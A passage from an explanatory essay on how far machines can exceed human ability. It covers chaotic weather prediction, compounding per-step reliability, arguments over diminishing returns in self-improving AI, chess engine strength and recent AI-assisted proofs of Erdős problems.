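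Chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow rapidly, limit prediction in a different way. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. A cleverer forecaster could make better use of the measurements but couldn't recover information they don't contain.

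Nobody knows exactly where this limit lies for real weather. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues put it at about two weeks in 2019. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used an AI model to make useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead, but they had adjusted the model's starting conditions using the weather that followed, which real forecasters can't do. Their result suggests the limit may be further off than people thought.

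Even without chaos, a machine may soon have few mistakes left to correct. A simple model on the blog Freedom to Tinker assumes that a machine's error rate keeps falling after it overtakes people. If people are right 95% of the time, even a perfect machine can get only five more answers right in every hundred. In the model, most of that gain comes soon after the machine overtakes people.

Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in a long task that any single mistake would ruin. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A machine only slightly better than us at each step could therefore be far better at the whole task. Superhuman performance isn't possible in every task, since people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, but nobody has shown that people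 are near a ceiling in science or engineering.

### When each improvement costs more

Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI systems will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became 18 times less productive, and companies kept up the pace of improvement only by spending far more.

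He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and some other tasks. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33 million-fold in 50 years, and he doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

However, whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. At 50 points per doubling of computing power, a thousandfold increase adds about 500 points to a chess program's rating. Ratings are logarithmic, so those 500 points multiply its odds of winning by about 18. That is much less than a thousand, as Thorstad says, but the odds keep growing exponentially as long as computing power also grows exponentially.

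Diminishing returns don't have to add up to a limit. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example in which they do, with each improvement half as large as the last:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

A system that improved like this could go on forever without more than doubling its intelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies with a series that also shrinks but eventually passes any number:

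1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞

The second series grows so slowly that it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. Neither series is based on measurements of minds, so they show only that "diminishing returns" can mean very different things.

Thorstad's evidence is about how quickly machines will improve, and he does not claim that very intelligent machines are impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several places where progress could stop. Intelligence may have limits, since even a perfect reasoner wouldn't know everything. Long before that, engineers could reach the limit of silicon chips or of neural networks, or a self-improving AI could get stuck because of weaknesses in its original design. Machines might therefore stall a little above us even if far better minds are possible.

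### Where machines already beat the best people

Chess provides the clearest measurements. Volunteers independent of the programs' developers rate the strongest chess programs, such as Stockfish, at around 3,600 points, about 700 above Magnus Carlsen's record. Carlsen at his best could expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games against them, according to the formula for chess ratings. But the programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so the gap between them and human players is approximate.

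Handicap matches directly test how far chess programs surpass strong human players. In 2007 the program Rybka gave up a pawn at the start of every game against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and still won the match 5½–2½. In 2016 Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with a different handicap in each, and won 2½–1½. The best programs now draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that organisers make them begin from unbalanced ones. They may therefore be close to perfect play, though nobody has solved chess.

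Mathematics has no such obvious limit. In January 2026 two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle, solved problem 728 on a list of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a separate program check every step, so nobody has to rely on the companies' word that the logic is valid. The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, after some feedback on a first attempt.

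Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what Erdős meant, and mathematicians had to reconstruct his question because the original wording was unclear. They also found earlier work that proved similar results by similar methods. The proof is new and independently verified, but it doesn't show that the systems are better than the best mathematicians. Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and some are open mainly because few people have tried them.

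Claims without a checked proof need more caution. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten research questions whose answers they had kept private. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's solutions were probably correct, then withdrew one after outsiders examined it. Companies have since announced results on much better-known problems. A verified solution to a problem that many leading mathematicians had failed to solve would be much stronger evidence of superhuman ability than the Erdős proof.
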